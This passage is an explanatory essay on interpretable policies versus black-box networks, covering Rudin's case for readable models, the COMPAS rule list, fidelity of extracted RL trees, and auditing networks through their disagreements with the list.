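Studies of trust in extracted policies usually cannot detect this problem. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning worked out a tree's actions and then rated their trust in the tree, but not in the network. Qian and colleagues had participants watch clips of both policies playing and rate their trust in each, but these ratings do not show whether either policy deserved that trust. The bail study could show that trust was misplaced because students who read the actual model rejected it.

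### The argument for running the readable model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for avoiding these problems by using an interpretable model from the start. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the reader does not know which ones. Rudin considers an explanation that is wrong in one case in ten too unreliable to support trust in either the explanation or the black box.

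An explanation can also make a model look worse than it is. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only variables correlated with race, such as age and criminal history, and not race itself.

Rudin also rejects the assumption that readable models must be less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list found by CORELS predicted arrests within two years about as well:

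1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A short list also gives people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If people make an error in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

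Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require developers to report how well interpretable models did on the same task.

The main reply is that a tree loses too much return on some tasks. On HalfCheetah, the running task, a tree earned little more than half its network's return. In the StarCraft II battle, Liu and colleagues' best extracted tree won 24% of its games, while a less readable student won 79%. Rudin's claim is mainly about data with naturally meaningful variables, such as age and previous offences. She accepts that some high-stakes applications might need a black box, though she had not come across such an application. Her argument is therefore stronger for bail and most treatment decisions than for controlling a robot's joints.

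Poor results from extracted trees do not prove that a task needs a network either, because a better search might find a better tree. Copying a network may also be the wrong way to obtain a readable policy. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found a related problem in prediction tasks, where some linear models fitted to networks' outputs matched the networks closely but predicted the real data less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. Anyone who wants to run a list should therefore also try optimising one for the task itself. Rudin's weaker rule would suit reinforcement learning well, since a developer who wants to keep a network could report its return beside that of the best list found so far.

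In medicine, nobody can run a list in a simulator first, so clinicians may approve it without knowing its return. Zhang and colleagues say that the aim of estimating a regime is often "not to directly dictate treatment to new patients". Clinicians' approval is a good reason to test the list in another study, but it doesn't justify treating patients with it.

Such a study might use the list for bipolar depression. Without the clause on race, the first-stage list adds bupropion for patients with a depression score above 8.625 and a placebo for everyone else. Investigators could recruit only patients above that score, randomise them to bupropion or a placebo, and use the same rule at week 6 in both groups. Patients with lower scores would add nothing to the comparison with a mood stabiliser alone, because they would get the same initial treatment either way.

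### Reviewing a network that stays in control

When the network performs too well to discard, the most useful addition to the list is a record of the states where the two disagree. In the warehouse example, a sample of 10,000 states would contain about 200 disagreements. The audit established that the list never accelerates near a person, so these disagreements must include all of the network's roughly 50 dangerous actions. An expert who read 20 randomly chosen disagreements would have less than a 1% chance of missing the problem, compared with about 90% for one who read 20 randomly chosen decisions by the network.

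Together, the list and the cases where it disagrees with the network describe everything the network did in the sample. The sample may still contain no case of a rare fault. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 decisions, a sample of 10,000 independent states has a 37% chance of missing it.

#### Fidelity in the states that matter

When a simple model stands in for a complex one, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting disagreements and marking the regions where the simple model is unreliable. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) advises checking the regions that matter for the intended use as well as the average score, because the same explanation can score differently under different distributions.

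In the drone study, about 68% of the disagreements between the trees and the network were in crowded areas, and only 7% were in states where another drone was within two cells. The paper gives this as the reason the safety results carried over so well. But 7% of a 2.1% disagreement rate is about 0.15% of all decisions. If drones were that close together in 1% of states, the trees would disagree with the network in about 15% of those states. If they were that close in 20% of states, the trees would disagree in less than 1% of them. The paper does not report how common such states are, so the reader cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. Reporting fidelity separately for each region would avoid this problem.

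Even if the list never takes control, it matters whether it agrees with the network in the states that the list's own choices lead to. A reader who uses the list to predict the next ten steps of a run follows its choices, and may end up in states that the network would not have reached. Qian and colleagues fit their trees only to states that the network visits, which suits a description of single decisions but does not test such forecasts.

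#### Clauses for costly mistakes

Weighting the data can keep a rare but important clause in the list. If an engineer counts a mistake near a person as 100 ordinary mistakes, the dangerous 0.5% of states carry about a third of the total weight, so a clause for them easily stays in the list despite a penalty of 0.01.

The weights should not come only from the network's Q-function, as they do in VIPER. If the network accelerates near people because its Q-function overestimates the value of doing so, the estimated values of accelerating and braking may be close, and these states would get little weight. Weights set by people or calculated from simulated outcomes do not depend on the network's estimates.

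#### States outside the training distribution

Garrido-Merchán points out that a state the network almost never visits adds almost nothing to the disagreement rate. A new warehouse layout could make such states common, and the original fidelity figure would then provide little information about the network.

The drone results likewise apply only to drones that start in random positions. The paper suggests that users who expect other positions, such as a tight cluster, can repeat the safety calculation without fitting new trees. This would check how the trees behave from the new positions, but the trees' 97.9% agreement with the networks was measured from the random ones. Users would need to measure it again before applying the new safety result to the networks.

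Extracted rules can also help identify where to test the network. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) extracts rules that cover part of a policy's behaviour and uses them to evaluate and improve it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirror the extracted rules, so that "if the pole leans left, push left" becomes "if the pole leans right, push right", and then override the network with the mirrored rule. If the return rises, the network was handling that side badly. The test does not depend on the list's fidelity, because it measures the return of the modified network. It will find little if the network is already close to perfect.

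#### Examining the network directly

Some methods avoid the fidelity problem by describing the network directly, without training a student to imitate it. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) starts from one decision in a task with discrete states and searches outwards for the connected region in which the network takes the same action. It also finds the smallest changes to the state that would alter the action. These results are exact, but each covers only one decision and the states around it.

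*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes summaries made of selected episodes or critical states. These summaries show only what the network did, so they cannot misreport an action as an if-then list can. They can omit important actions, though, and the reader has to guess what the network does in situations the summary leaves out.

The drone study also recommends monitoring the system while it runs, because checks made beforehand may not hold in new conditions. An approved list could be part of the monitor. In the warehouse, the vehicle could brake whenever the list has a rule to brake for a person but the network's output is to accelerate. The vehicle would then follow the rule the expert approved in those states, and the network would control it in all others.
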